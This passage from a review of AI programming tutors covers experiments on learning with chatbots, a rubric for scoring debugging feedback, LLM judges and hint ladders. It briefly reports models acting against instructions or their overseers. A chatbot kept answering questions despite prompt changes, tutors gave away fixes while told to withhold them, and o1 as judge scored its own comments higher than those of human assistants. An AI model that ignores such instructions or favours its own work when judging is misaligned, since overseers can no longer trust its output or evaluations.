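| Repeatedly had it debug their code | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people with the highest scores had received complete code, but unlike those who delegated everything, they then asked questions about it, much as a student does with a worked example. The people who had the assistant do their debugging were the slowest and scored lowest. Of the six groups, they were the most like a student who submits a faulty program and gets it back repaired.

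However, these groups averaged only about four people, because the 26 AI users were divided among six patterns. The participants also chose how to work. Someone who found Trio difficult would have had more errors for the assistant to debug and would probably have scored badly on any quiz. The experiment didn't include a guarded tutor, so it can't show whether one would have prevented the loss. Its participants were not beginners, and they were told to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to delegate work to the assistant.

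Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of randomized trials with 1,222 people. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), AI help improved participants' immediate performance but lowered their later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

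### When unguarded AI did no harm

The main contrary result in programming comes from younger learners. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written a program as text. The learners worked on 45 tasks over seven training sessions. Half of the learners could describe what they wanted in words and have Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, insert the program into their editor. Codex could solve 41 of the 45 tasks from the task description alone.

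Learners with Codex completed 1.15 times as many of the code-writing tasks as those without it, and their correctness scores were 1.8 times as high. On a test without Codex right after the training, they did about as well as the others. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among learners who had scored well on an initial test in Scratch, a language in which children assemble programs from blocks, those who had used Codex did significantly better a week later.

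This shows that complete solutions need not harm beginners, at least under the conditions of this course. After each task, the learners had to modify the code by hand, so they couldn't just submit a generated program. The Codex group did as well as the control group on these modifications, which suggests that the learners in it understood much of the code they were given. The course also offered documentation written for novices and feedback from instructors. For the run-length program, the equivalent would be to show the repaired function and then have the student change it so that a single `A` becomes `A` instead of `A1`. But with only about 35 learners in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

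Outside programming, ordinary chatbots have sometimes improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students randomly allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate test without AI, and 0.21 higher a week later. About 70% of those students used AI, most often to have a concept explained. They also spent a larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing.

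The task may explain why this result differs from the one in Turkey. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students could let the chatbot do the writing and still learn the facts about the topic that the test covered. In a programming exercise, the chatbot takes over the skill the course is meant to teach. Even so, students who mainly had AI write their essays did worse at the later session than those who used it for explanations.

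Making students wait for help is not always useful. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025) describes an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some had one only after a period of reading alone, and some had just the textbook. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with access throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a blog post on the research. The experiment compared early with late access, not answers with hints, but it suggests that not every restriction helps.

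### AI that instructors designed

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much larger trial that found a clear gain. It involved 7,200 students in applied science, technology and mathematics courses. The instructors decided what to build, and the researchers gave them technical support. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the AI immediately or one term later, and compared exam results with those from earlier years. Most exams were on paper and supervised.

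Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes that had to wait, or by 0.26 with each class weighted equally. Engagement and course evaluations did not change detectably. Many of the designs resembled a guarded tutor. Nineteen classes had coaching agents that questioned students about their reasoning, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their thinking before they got an answer. One instructor reported that a chatbot kept answering the discussion questions despite several changes to its prompt.

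The trial shows that using AI in a course can improve unassisted exam results, which the guarded tutor in Turkey did not do. It doesn't show that withholding answers caused the improvement. Classes used AI for an average of three teaching purposes, such as extra practice, simulations and help finding course material, and the trial was too small to compare designs. Extra practice, the feature students praised most often, might alone account for much of the gain.

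The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in Taiwan in which nearly 800 high school students learned Python with the same AI tutor, which did not give away answers. Half received practice problems in a fixed order, and the other half received problems that the system chose to match their progress. The second group did better on the final exam and spent about twice as long practising. Since both groups had the same tutor, the difference in exam results must have come from the choice of problems or the additional practice.

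Students also have to use a tutor for its design to matter. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford research brief that cites a study in which 40–47% of students never opened the AI platform when left to work independently. Students might also avoid a tutor that withholds too much, or turn to a chatbot without guardrails.

### Random assignment and students' own choices

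The conclusions these experiments support depend on what the researchers assigned at random, which in most of them was access to AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before they start, so a later difference in test scores is probably an effect of access. This reasoning applies to the lower quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the higher test scores in Contractor and Reyes's, and the lack of a clear effect in the laboratory experiments of Lehmann and colleagues.

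Participants chose how to use the AI, so comparisons between ways of using it don't establish cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore treats the average loss in Shen and Tamkin's results as causal, but the contrast between the six patterns of use as only descriptive. The same limit applies to comparisons between requests for solutions and requests for explanations in the studies by Lehmann, Liu, and Contractor and Reyes. People who ask for explanations tend to do better afterwards in all of these studies, which is some evidence that explanations help. But curious or well-prepared people may ask for more explanations, and they would also do better without AI. A student who wants the answer won't necessarily learn more if a tutor responds with an explanation.

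The outage study and the comparison of copy and paste fall in between. Students couldn't choose when the outages happened, which is nearly as good as random assignment, but the researchers had to infer who used ChatGPT. The copy-and-paste comparison is between two experiments held three weeks apart with different participants, so something else may also have differed.

Only two experiments, one in Turkey and one with Iris in Munich, directly compared a guarded tutor with an unguarded chatbot and with no AI. In Turkey, students who used the guarded tutor scored higher on the exam than those who used the chatbot, but the Munich experiment detected no difference in learning. The Turkish result doesn't separate the effect of withholding solutions from that of giving the model correct ones. A cleaner experiment would give the tutor and the chatbot the same reference solution and information about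 common mistakes, let only the chatbot show code, and test the students a week later on a new exercise without AI.

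## Criteria for a good response and how to score one

An AI tutor that never gives away a solution can still give poor help. To improve it, a designer has to decide what a good response contains and then score real responses against that standard. Researchers have proposed several sets of criteria that overlap a good deal. These criteria are based mostly on teaching experience and general research on feedback, and the researchers did not test whether students learn more from responses that score higher.

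### Three criteria and the reasons for them

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez set out three criteria. Feedback should guide students towards the solution without including code that implements it, because students learn by working towards the solution. It doesn't have to name every issue in the program. It should never name a *non-existent issue*, a fault the program doesn't have, because beginners are still learning to judge such statements and may be misled.

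The ban on code is too narrow because it allows solutions in words. *Solution code* is code that solves the exercise, or the part the student was stuck on, when the student copies it in. A *solution in words* contains no code but states the exact fix, so the student only has to type it. *Desirable Characteristics for AI Teaching Assistants in Programming Education* (Denny, MacNeil and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from CodeHelp, a tutor designed never to write solution code. The student's function was supposed to find repeated values in an array, but it compared each value with itself. CodeHelp's reply told the student to start the inner loop from `i + 1` instead of `i`, which obeys the ban but leaves the student nothing to find.

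Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez base the criterion about naming only some issues on their own teaching experience. They write that student and teacher usually work in rounds, and the program gets closer to a correct one each time. Other researchers have used a stricter standard alongside this criterion. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) used an expert's ratings of 150 comments that GPT-3.5 had written on the Aalto students' programs. The expert found that 82 comments named all the actual issues and 127 named at least one, so the model's success rate is 55% or 85%, depending on the standard.

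For students who can resubmit, the lower standard seems right, and naming a single issue may make a response more reliable. Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, had GPT-4 Turbo comment on 30 faulty programs using two prompts. A plain request for feedback produced comments averaging 411 words, and experts judged 82% of them correct. A prompt that asked for a one- or two-sentence hint about one bug produced comments averaging 36 words, and 97% were correct. The second prompt also told the model to work out the bugs and fixes first, so length may not fully explain the higher accuracy.

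Naming only some issues works less well when there is no next round. In a Java course that Zhang, Dong and colleagues describe in *Students' Perceptions and Preferences of Generative Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Programming*, students received comments a day or two after their grades, so an issue left out might never come up again. The choice of issue also matters. If a submission fails its tests, a response that discusses only a variable name helps very little, even if the name is a real issue. A better criterion is that the response names at least one issue that explains a failed test.

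### Types of feedback

A response can contain several kinds of information. In their review of feedback tools, Keuning and colleagues sorted feedback messages with categories from the psychologist Susanne Narciss. Applied to the run-length program, they look like this:

| Type of feedback | What it gives the student | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task constraints | What the exercise requires or forbids | Every run in the input must appear in the output. |
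| Concepts | An explanation or example of an idea | A variable keeps its value after a loop ends. |
| Mistakes | What is wrong, such as a failed test | For `AAABB`, the function returns `A3`. |
| How to proceed | A next step or a correction | Write down `count` after each pass through the loop. |
| Metacognition | Help with planning and checking one's own work | Which other input would show whether your change works? |

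Feedback of the same type can give away more or less of the solution. Advice on how to proceed, for example, can be a suggestion to trace `count` or the exact line to add. So a designer who tells a model to "give next steps" still has to decide whether it may give the solution.

Good responses often combine types. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (Wang, 2026) required each generated message to contain an observation about the program, an action the student could take and a way for the student to check the result. After an automatic repair step, 519 of 544 messages had all three parts. For the run-length program, such a message could point out that `AAABB` gives `A3`, suggest writing down `count` after each pass, and propose testing `AAAA` afterwards. This requirement checks only form, because a message can have all three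 parts and still be false.

### What students and instructors ask for

Denny and colleagues surveyed 813 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The students used CodeHelp on one code-writing exercise and two debugging exercises, then described the most important characteristics of an assistant like CodeHelp. Many wanted it to point them to the part of the program that needed work and let them reach the solution themselves. They also asked for short explanations in plain language, accuracy, and help that used "only methods taught in class".

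The students gave these answers to a coursework question just after using a tool that withholds code. Denny and colleagues note that in earlier one-to-one interviews, students were readier to admit that they sometimes just wanted the answer, especially near a deadline. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, found that 68% of the 90 students they surveyed preferred direct help to indirect help, while 62% of the 50 educators preferred indirect help. Even so, the students rated requests to generate code as the least valuable kind of question for learning. They seem to want help they can act on at once, but not necessarily a finished program.

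Both groups gave some of their lowest ratings to Socratic questions, which guide students to an answer without stating it. The educators preferred hints, step-by-step plans and example code. But educators in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) recommended Socratic questioning and wanted AI to ask students more questions. Teachers evidently disagree, so a designer shouldn't assume that a question is always the better response.

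When students act as tutors, they often give the fix. Pădurean and colleagues had more than 700 students at Auckland write feedback on other people's faulty programs. In a sample of 300 comments, 77% were correct and 46% stated how to fix the program. The researchers had first shown the students a corrected version and asked for feedback that would help someone understand and fix the issues, which probably encouraged them to include the fix. Still, the result suggests that many students see giving the fix as a normal part of helping.

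Tying the comment to the student's own program is less controversial. Zhang and colleagues gave students two ChatGPT comments on each of four assignments, one written with the student's code in the prompt and one without. In 74 of 102 survey responses, students preferred the comment based on their code, most often because it was more specific. One of these comments explained that the student had compared strings with the wrong operator, while the comment written without the code only advised reviewing the logic.

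The changes instructors make to AI feedback show what they prioritize. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026), in *ValiAssist*, watched ten people with teaching experience review AI comments on student programs. In about 70% of 178 decisions, the instructors consulted the student's program as well as the comment. One rewrote comments because they "did not point out the key mistake" the student had made. In a second study, 12 instructors wrote 83 rules for such comments. The largest group, with 28 rules, was meant to make comments concise, often by cutting greetings and encouragement. Another 20 kept out complete solutions and direct answers. Eight required particular content, such as an explanation of Python's `range` function, and only two required a positive tone.

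These counts reflect what instructors disliked in the drafts they were editing. Language models are usually friendly and wordy by default, so instructors had much more reason to ask for brevity than for warmth. None of the ten categories of rules was about accuracy, although instructors in the first study corrected inaccurate comments. Instructors can correct a false statement when they see it, but it is hard to write a general rule that prevents false statements.

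Students disagree about tone. Of the suggestions Zhang and colleagues collected, three asked for more encouragement and five for more criticism. A reasonable default is a measured tone, in which the response addresses the student directly, is polite, and praises only what is right. Specific praise can be useful information. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* that students who learn only that an answer is wrong sometimes change the parts that were right. A student with the run-length program might alter the loop, so it helps to mention that the counting works.

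### A short rubric

Chen and colleagues developed their rubric for first replies in a different kind of exercise, where students explain in plain English what a short piece of code does. It awards 0 to 2 points each for acknowledging what is right, identifying an issue, giving guidance, concealing the answer and sounding like a conversation. They considered a scale from 0 to 3 but couldn't reliably distinguish that many levels. In their experience, a 0 on any criterion made a response unacceptable, while the difference between 1 and 2 mattered much less.

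They used it to compare 90 comments by OpenAI's o1 with 270 by nine teaching assistants, who had received similar guidelines. Out of 10 points, o1 averaged 8.50, and the assistants' averages ranged from 5.97 to 9.63. The model was more consistent, and 79% of its comments scored at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants' comments.

For debugging, a rubric needs a separate item for truth, which Chen and colleagues' version lacks. It can drop tone as a separate item, since they found that recent models almost always get full marks for it. The following version combines their approach with the criteria above:

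| Item | Score | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes or no | Everything the response states or implies about the program is correct. |
| Solution withheld | Yes or no | The response contains neither solution code nor a solution in words. |
| Issue | 0–2 | 2: makes clear a real issue that explains a failed test. 1: only implies it, or names a minor one. 0: names none. |
| Next step | 0–2 | 2: gives an action the student can take now that leads towards the cause or the repair. 1: gives an action that leads only part of the way. 0: gives none, or one that makes things worse. |
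| Own program | 0–2 | 2: refers to this program's lines, variables or output. 1: fits the program but is general. 0: would fit almost any program. |
| Level | 0–2 | 2: short, plain and within what the course has taught. 1: partly so. 0: too long or too advanced to follow. |

A response always fails if it gets a "no" for truth. It also fails if it gets a "no" for withholding the solution while the student is still meant to find the fix, as is the case for the first reply. If a teacher decides to reveal more after the student has made several real attempts, the withholding criterion no longer applies. When the program is faulty, a response also fails if it scores 0 for the issue or the next step, because it gives the student nothing to work with. Responses that pass can be compared by their points, up to 8.

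If the submission is already correct, the response should confirm that the program works, and any issue it names is non-existent. Suggestions that are true but irrelevant also need some care. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024), the stronger models often proposed improvements such as replacing a loop with a built-in function, and the raters counted irrelevant issues as errors. For the run-length program, a model might recommend Python's `groupby`, which collects equal neighbouring items. This works, but the response loses points for level because a beginner who is learning loops would have to abandon a nearly correct program for a tool the course may not have covered.

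### Four responses to the run-length program

Suppose the student submits the program that loses its last run, and a tutor could send any of these as its first reply:

- A: the corrected function, with the guarded line after the loop.
- B: "After the loop, add the last character and its count."
- C: "What does your function return for `AAABB`, and which run is missing?"
- D: "`count` should start at 0."

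| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solution withheld | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Issue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Next step | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Own program | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Points | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Result | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Response A gets 7 points because it is correct, keeps the student's own lines and is easy to act on. It loses one point because the student has to compare the two versions to see what was wrong. It still fails, because the student can paste it in without finding the mistake. On points alone it would tie with Response C, so withholding the solution must be a requirement rather than another scored item.

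Response B contains no code, and some teachers would accept it. The student still has to know how to get the last character of a string and turn a number into text. But the hard part of this exercise is noticing that the last run never gets written, and B points that out. Chen and colleagues' rubric gives 0 for concealment when a response supplies "the exact missing piece", and 1 when it reveals part of the answer but not that piece. Two careful raters could disagree about B. A teacher who taught `s[-1]` last week and wants students to practise it might give B a higher score than one whose students all know it. B also doesn't mention the empty string, so a student who follows it literally will write code that crashes on that input, but this can wait for the next round of feedback.

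Only response C passes. It makes clear that a run is missing and directs the student to the function's output. It gets only 1 for the next step because it describes only the symptom. If the failed test has already displayed `A3` beside the expected `A3B2`, the student learns almost nothing new and may still not know where to look. Under Chen and colleagues' rubric, C would be unacceptable because it doesn't acknowledge anything the student got right.

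A better version is: "Your function counts both runs in `AAABB` correctly. What does `count` hold when the loop ends, and what happens to that number?" This gets all 8 points because it tells the student which part works and points to the cause, but still leaves the student to decide what to add and where.

Response D is false. With `count` starting at 0, `AAABB` gives `A2`, so the last run is still missing and the first is now wrong. If the student also resets `count` to 0 inside the loop, `ABC` gives `A0B0`. D still gets full marks for referring to the student's program and for being short and plain. A student has little reason to doubt it, because it names a real variable, proposes a definite change, and beginners often make mistakes with starting values. D is the most harmful of the four because a student who follows it breaks a correct line and may misunderstand how counting works, while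 a student who pastes in A has a working program to study.

### When criteria conflict

The easiest way to avoid giving away a solution is to be vague. "Check your code carefully and think about special cases" is true and reveals nothing, but it would fit almost any faulty program. It scores 0 on the rubric for both the issue and the next step, which disqualifies it. Chen and colleagues give a real example in which a student used the word "input" when describing a function. The reply began "Super close!" and asked the student to consider whether the function asks for user input. The raters gave it 2 points for concealment but 0 for both identifying an issue and giving guidance, because the student's actual weakness was describing the code line by line.

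Vague hints can also mislead. A student told to "look at your loop again" in the run-length program may change the range of a loop that is already correct.

Pădurean and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model to withhold the fix tends to make its responses less specific. With the plain prompt, 97% of GPT-4 Turbo's comments gave the fix and 100% mentioned variables from the program. With the prompt that forbade answers and code, 7% gave the fix and 23% mentioned variables. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share that mentioned variables fell from 72% to 15%. A hint can be useful without naming a variable, but designers should score specificity separately because they would miss this change if they measured only leaked solutions.

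When the bug is a missing line, specific feedback risks giving away the solution, because the line's location is most of the answer. For example, a question about `count` at the end of the loop tells the student roughly where to look. The feedback passes if the student still has something substantial to work out, but a grader can't judge that from the rubric without information about the student's previous attempts.

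Conciseness can conflict with explanation. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of nine assistants and one model, those that wrote longer comments tended to score higher, but with so few the correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant. The assistant with the highest average score wrote 65 words per comment, and the assistant who wrote the most, 83 words, scored below the model. Instructors who ask for brevity mostly want to remove filler, and explaining a concept is filler only if the student already knows it.

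Students' preferences can also conflict with a course's learning goals. Many students would probably prefer response B to C. A designer can reduce the conflict by making hints easier to act on, since students' main complaint about indirect help is that it doesn't help them make progress. But graders should not use students' preferences to decide whether B passes.

### How far raters agree

A rubric is useful only if different people give the same response similar scores. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

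*κ* = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*P* is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and *C* is the share in which they would agree if each kept their own totals of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers often call values between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores or checks another model's response. Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the 150 comments on the Aalto programs and compared its verdicts with the expert's. The two agreed 75% of the time on whether a comment named all the issues. The expert had answered yes for 82 comments and GPT-4 for 113, so they would agree on about 52% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.48. It was 0.40 for whether the comment avoided non-existent issues and 0.22 for whether it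 named at least one real issue.

GPT-4 was too lenient, approving nearly every comment that the expert had found complete but also about half of those the expert had found incomplete. It was much better at detecting unwanted content, such as a model solution that the prompt had forbidden. The researchers report perfect detection in preliminary tests but give no figures. Spotting a block of code is easier than deciding whether a stated fault exists, which requires understanding the student's program.

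Human raters don't agree perfectly either. In the later study by Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, two of the researchers independently rated 79 comments on Python programs and reached a kappa of 0.49 before discussing their differences. Pădurean and colleagues' two experts reached 0.63 on 30 comments written by students, using mostly factual yes-or-no items such as whether the comment gave a fix. An LLM judge that reaches 0.5 may therefore agree with an expert about as well as another expert would.

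Most judges in that later study fell well short of this. Across 399 comments, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.30, and the other five models scored between 0 and 0.09, mainly because they answered yes to almost everything. A majority vote among three small models did no better than chance. Giving the judge a correct list of the program's bugs raised the kappa of Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.09 to 0.40, but raised GPT-4o's only from 0.30 to 0.33. Instructors who reuse exercises could prepare such lists for common faulty submissions.

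Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. Three researchers practised on three rounds of 20 comments, discussed their disagreements after each round, and then scored the rest independently. OpenAI's o1 scored the same 360 comments with the rubric but without the practice. The kappas below are a weighted version, in which a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

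| Criterion | Between pairs of researchers | Between o1 and each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing the answer | 0.67–0.75 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Acknowledging what is right | 0.52–0.61 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Giving guidance | 0.52–0.60 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Identifying an issue | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.28 |
| Conversational tone | 0.24–0.46 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Total score | 0.55–0.58 | 0.31–0.41 |

Both people and the model agreed best on whether a comment gave away the answer. The low kappa values for tone are misleading, because the researchers gave identical scores more than 90% of the time. Nearly every comment got 2 points, so chance agreement was very high and a few differences were enough to lower kappa. The low values for identifying an issue are more worrying, since identifying issues is central to feedback on a faulty program.

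Compared with the researchers, o1 also gave higher scores to its own comments and lower scores to the teaching assistants' comments, including for concealment. A designer who lets the same model write and judge responses may therefore underestimate how often it gives away solutions. Chen and colleagues warn that using a different model may not remove this bias.

LLM judges can be too strict as well. Tang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decide, in 240 cases, whether a comment needed changing to meet a written teaching preference. It flagged 99% of the comments that needed a change, but only 61% of the comments it flagged needed one. Used as a filter, a judge like this would send many acceptable hints back for rewriting.

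All these judges are several model generations old. Newer models understand beginners' programs better, which should help them decide whether an issue exists. They may still disagree with teachers about whether response B reveals too much, because teachers disagree about that themselves. Before relying on any judge, a course team can have two people score the same 50 or so responses, discuss the differences, and add the difficult cases to the rubric as examples. The team can then check how closely the model's scores match theirs on new responses.

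Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues advise against using an LLM judge to decide whether a single response is good enough to show a student. They consider it more suitable for comparing prompts or models over many responses, alongside human ratings. The judge's errors partly cancel out in such a comparison if it overrates both sides equally, but not if one of the models being compared is the judge itself.

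## Choosing how much to reveal

A first reply should leave the fix to the student, but it could still be anything from a word of encouragement to a long description of the method. The tutor also has to decide what to say when the student comes back with the same fault. A *hint ladder* puts the kinds of help in a fixed order, from least to most revealing. The *help ceiling* is the most revealing kind allowed in a reply, and it can change from one reply to the next. The tutor may reveal less than the ceiling allows.

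### Eight rungs for one faulty program

Pisan built a tutor for two university courses on data structures and gave it a ladder of eight rungs, numbered H0 to H7. For the run-length program that loses its last run, replies on the five lowest rungs could look like this:

| Rung | Kind of help | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledge and encourage | "You have a complete program, and first versions often fail some tests." |
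| H1 | Restate or clarify the exercise | "The function should write each run as its character followed by its length, so `AAABB` becomes `A3B2`." |
| H2 | Point to a concept, slide or definition | "Look at the slide on loops and variables again. A variable keeps its value after a loop ends." |
| H3 | Ask about the very next step | "What does `count` hold when the loop ends, and what happens to that number?" |
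| H4 | Describe the approach in words | "The function has to write each run once the run has ended. List the ways a run can end, and check that your program writes the run in each case." |

On H5, the tutor works through an example from a different problem, such as a function that splits a string at its commas:

```python
def split_at_commas(s):
    parts = []
    word = ""
    for c in s:
        if c == ",":
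            parts.append(word)
            word = ""
        else:
            word += c
    parts.append(word)
    return parts
```

The tutor would explain that the function saves a word when it reaches a comma. No comma follows the last word, so the function saves it after the loop.

H6 is pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, with the key lines left blank:

```
for each character after the first:
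    if it equals the one before, add 1 to count
    otherwise, write the finished run and reset count
after the loop:
    ________
return out
```

H7 is the full solution, which here is the student's function with the guarded line after the loop.

Pisan's tutor may show no code up to H4 and progressively more from H5. But the amount of code doesn't determine whether the student still has something to find. The H4 reply in the table leaves the student to notice that a run can also end because the string ends. If the tutor added "so write the last run after the loop", the reply would become a solution in words. Pisan's tutor made this mistake in tests when it told a simulated student "you wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than". The reply contained no code, but a second model that checked the replies counted it as giving the answer. Pisan then changed the instructions for the low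 rungs so that the tutor points to an area of the program and asks one question, without naming the bug or the fix.

For this fault, H5 is the last reply that is still a clue. The student has to see that a run is like a word between commas, notice that their own program lacks the matching line, and write that line with different variables. H6 contains no Python, but the blank after the loop shows where the missing line belongs, which is most of the answer. The same outline would be a fair clue for a student who already knows that the last run needs writing and is practising how to express it in Python.

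H0 and H1, at the bottom of the ladder, give nothing away, but neither names an issue or offers a next step, so they are rarely enough on their own as a reply to a faulty program. H1 helps a student who has misread the exercise, but H3 is a better place to start for most others.

### What happened when researchers tried other ladders

*Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models* (Heickal and Lan, 2024) divides feedback into five levels. Level 0 gives only a verdict, correct or incorrect. Level 1 adds a test case that fails, level 2 explains the error without suggesting an edit, level 3 gives the error's location, and level 4 gives the edit. Heickal and Lan had GPT-4 write all five levels for 15 faulty student programs. Ten students, instructors and researchers then rated how well each reply matched its level and how much it would help.

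GPT-4 followed the definitions of levels 0 and 1 almost perfectly but followed the higher ones less closely. At level 4, it often wrote out a whole program instead of the edit. In the published example, the exercise was to add two numbers but return 20 whenever the sum was between 10 and 19, and the student's condition could never be true. The level 2 reply was supposed to explain only the error, but it stated the correct condition in full. This matters more for teaching than the level 4 problem, because a student could have typed in the new condition without understanding what was wrong with the old one. Designers therefore can't assume that a reply the model labels as a hint will withhold the solution.

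The raters' average correlation with one another was only 0.28, so small differences between levels mean little. But they consistently found the feedback worse for programs that passed more than 80% of their tests than for programs that passed fewer than 20%. Nearly correct programs tend to have subtle faults, and two raters mistook some for correct ones.

The best order of the levels also depends on the fault. When a line is missing, as in the run-length program, a tutor should give the location later than in Heickal and Lan's ladder.

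In *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024) watched 12 novices think aloud as they worked on three data analysis tasks in Python. Each request for help produced four hints. The student first saw the vaguest one, which said where to focus, and could click for more specific ones: a description of what to do next, example code for a similar problem, and finally the exact code for the next step.

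Hints in words were often enough to help students fix logic errors. In one task, students had to find the most common personality type among women, but some counted everyone. When a hint suggested filtering the data for women, one student reread the task and corrected the program. Another read the same hint aloud and still didn't see the mistake.

Hints in words worked less well for students who didn't know what to do next or how to write it. One student had forgotten the syntax of a `for` loop. The hint in words covered only what she already knew, but the example code helped her continue. In 59% of the cases where experts judged the hint appropriate, students made the right change after seeing the example code. They needed the exact code in only five cases. However, the students who used the example had already read two vaguer hints, which may have prepared them for it.

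Vague hints carried other risks, so revealing less is not automatically safer. A third of the students were frustrated when a hint repeated something they knew. Three false hints, all in words rather than code, led students to make wrong changes. The students noticed every error in the example code or exact code. With so few students and errors, this is only suggestive, but it makes sense because students can compare code with their own program line by line.

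### What should set the help ceiling

How much to reveal depends mostly on the kind of difficulty the student is having. A student who hasn't noticed that the last run is missing needs a clue in words, because example code would point out the problem for them. A student who has noticed, but doesn't know how to get the last character of a string, needs to see some syntax. Both may submit the same faulty program, so the tutor may have to ask what the student has worked out so far.

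Skill is the usual basis for adjusting help automatically. Pisan's tutor keeps an estimate of each student's mastery of each topic and computes the ceiling in a fixed order:

1. Lower mastery gives a higher ceiling. If a question involves several topics, the student's weakest one counts.
2. If the student has shown faulty code and asked for help, the ceiling is at least H4.
3. If the instructor has switched on an "explain mode", the ceiling rises to the full solution.
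4. If the student is taking an exam on the topic, the ceiling drops to almost no help, even in explain mode.
5. Any restriction for bad conduct applies last, so that nothing can lift it.

The student can't raise the ceiling by demanding the answer. Giving weaker students more guidance also agrees with the expertise reversal effect.

The second step corrects a mistake in the first. A student who has written several correct loops will have a high mastery estimate, so the tutor will set a low ceiling to make them think for themselves. But the estimate describes what the student usually manages, while a request for debugging help concerns one program that has gone wrong. The student who wrote the run-length program clearly understands loops, comparisons and counters. Under a ceiling of H2, the tutor could only refer them to a slide about loops, which would probably teach them nothing. Under a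 ceiling of H4, it can direct their attention to the end of the loop and still withhold the fix.

Pisan added this minimum after finding that useful replies to honest debugging questions exceeded a ceiling that was too low. At first it did not apply to messages such as "here is my code, what is wrong?", because the system classified them as questions rather than attempts. It now applies to any message that involves the student's code. These tests used about two dozen messages from scripted students, so they show that the rule works as intended but not that it helps anyone learn.

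A tutor can easily count failed attempts, but the count needs interpretation. Wang analysed 2,755 failed submissions from an introductory Python course, each from a student who had already tried the same task. In 1,252 cases (45%), the student still hadn't solved the task after two more attempts, but in more than half, the student had. A tutor that gave stronger help after every second failure would therefore interrupt many students who were about to succeed.

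Wang tried to use students' earlier submissions to predict who would stay stuck, with limited success. A rule based on the predictions flagged 17.8% of the failed submissions and caught 25.2% of the persistent failures. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 18%. Wang recommends giving more help when a student continues to struggle, not after a fixed delay. One practical sign of continued difficulty is that the student has changed the program and the same test still fails for the same reason. Resubmitting an unchanged program shouldn't count, or students could reach the solution just by resubmitting.

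The share of tests a program passes is a poor guide to how much help its author needs. The run-length program passes only the empty-string test, but one short addition would fix it.

In an exam, the tutor should give almost no help. For graded homework, the teacher must first decide whether the grade should reflect what students can do alone. If it should, a skill-based ceiling is unfair, because it gives some students more of the answer than others for the same marks. Setting the same ceiling of H4 for everyone until the deadline avoids this, and the tutor can offer the higher rungs afterwards. This reason for treating everyone alike doesn't apply to ungraded practice.

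### Raising help after failure and lowering it after success

Research on human tutoring in the 1970s, by David Wood and others, produced a simple rule called *contingent shift*: give more help after the learner fails and less after the learner succeeds. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a set of test cases for AI teaching agents, includes an example in which a test score suggests the wrong adjustment. Two invented learners, Avery and Blair, work through the same six steps. Avery fails the two hardest steps as the tutor gives less and less help. Blair completes every step, but the tutor keeps giving nearly complete help. A week later, Avery gets 5 out of 6 on a test and Blair gets 3. The record of the steps suggests that Blair needs less help despite the lower score, because the tutor never let Blair practise alone, and that Avery needs more help on the difficult steps.

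Hou and colleagues built the rule into CoMeT, an AI programming tutor. They divided each exercise into a few decisions on which the program depends, and the tutor climbs a short ladder for one decision at a time. If its last reply was on rung *r*, the next rung is:

- 1, if the student made use of the help
- *r* + 1, if the tutor gave help and the student didn't use it
- *r*, if neither applies, for example because the student asked a factual question that the tutor could simply answer

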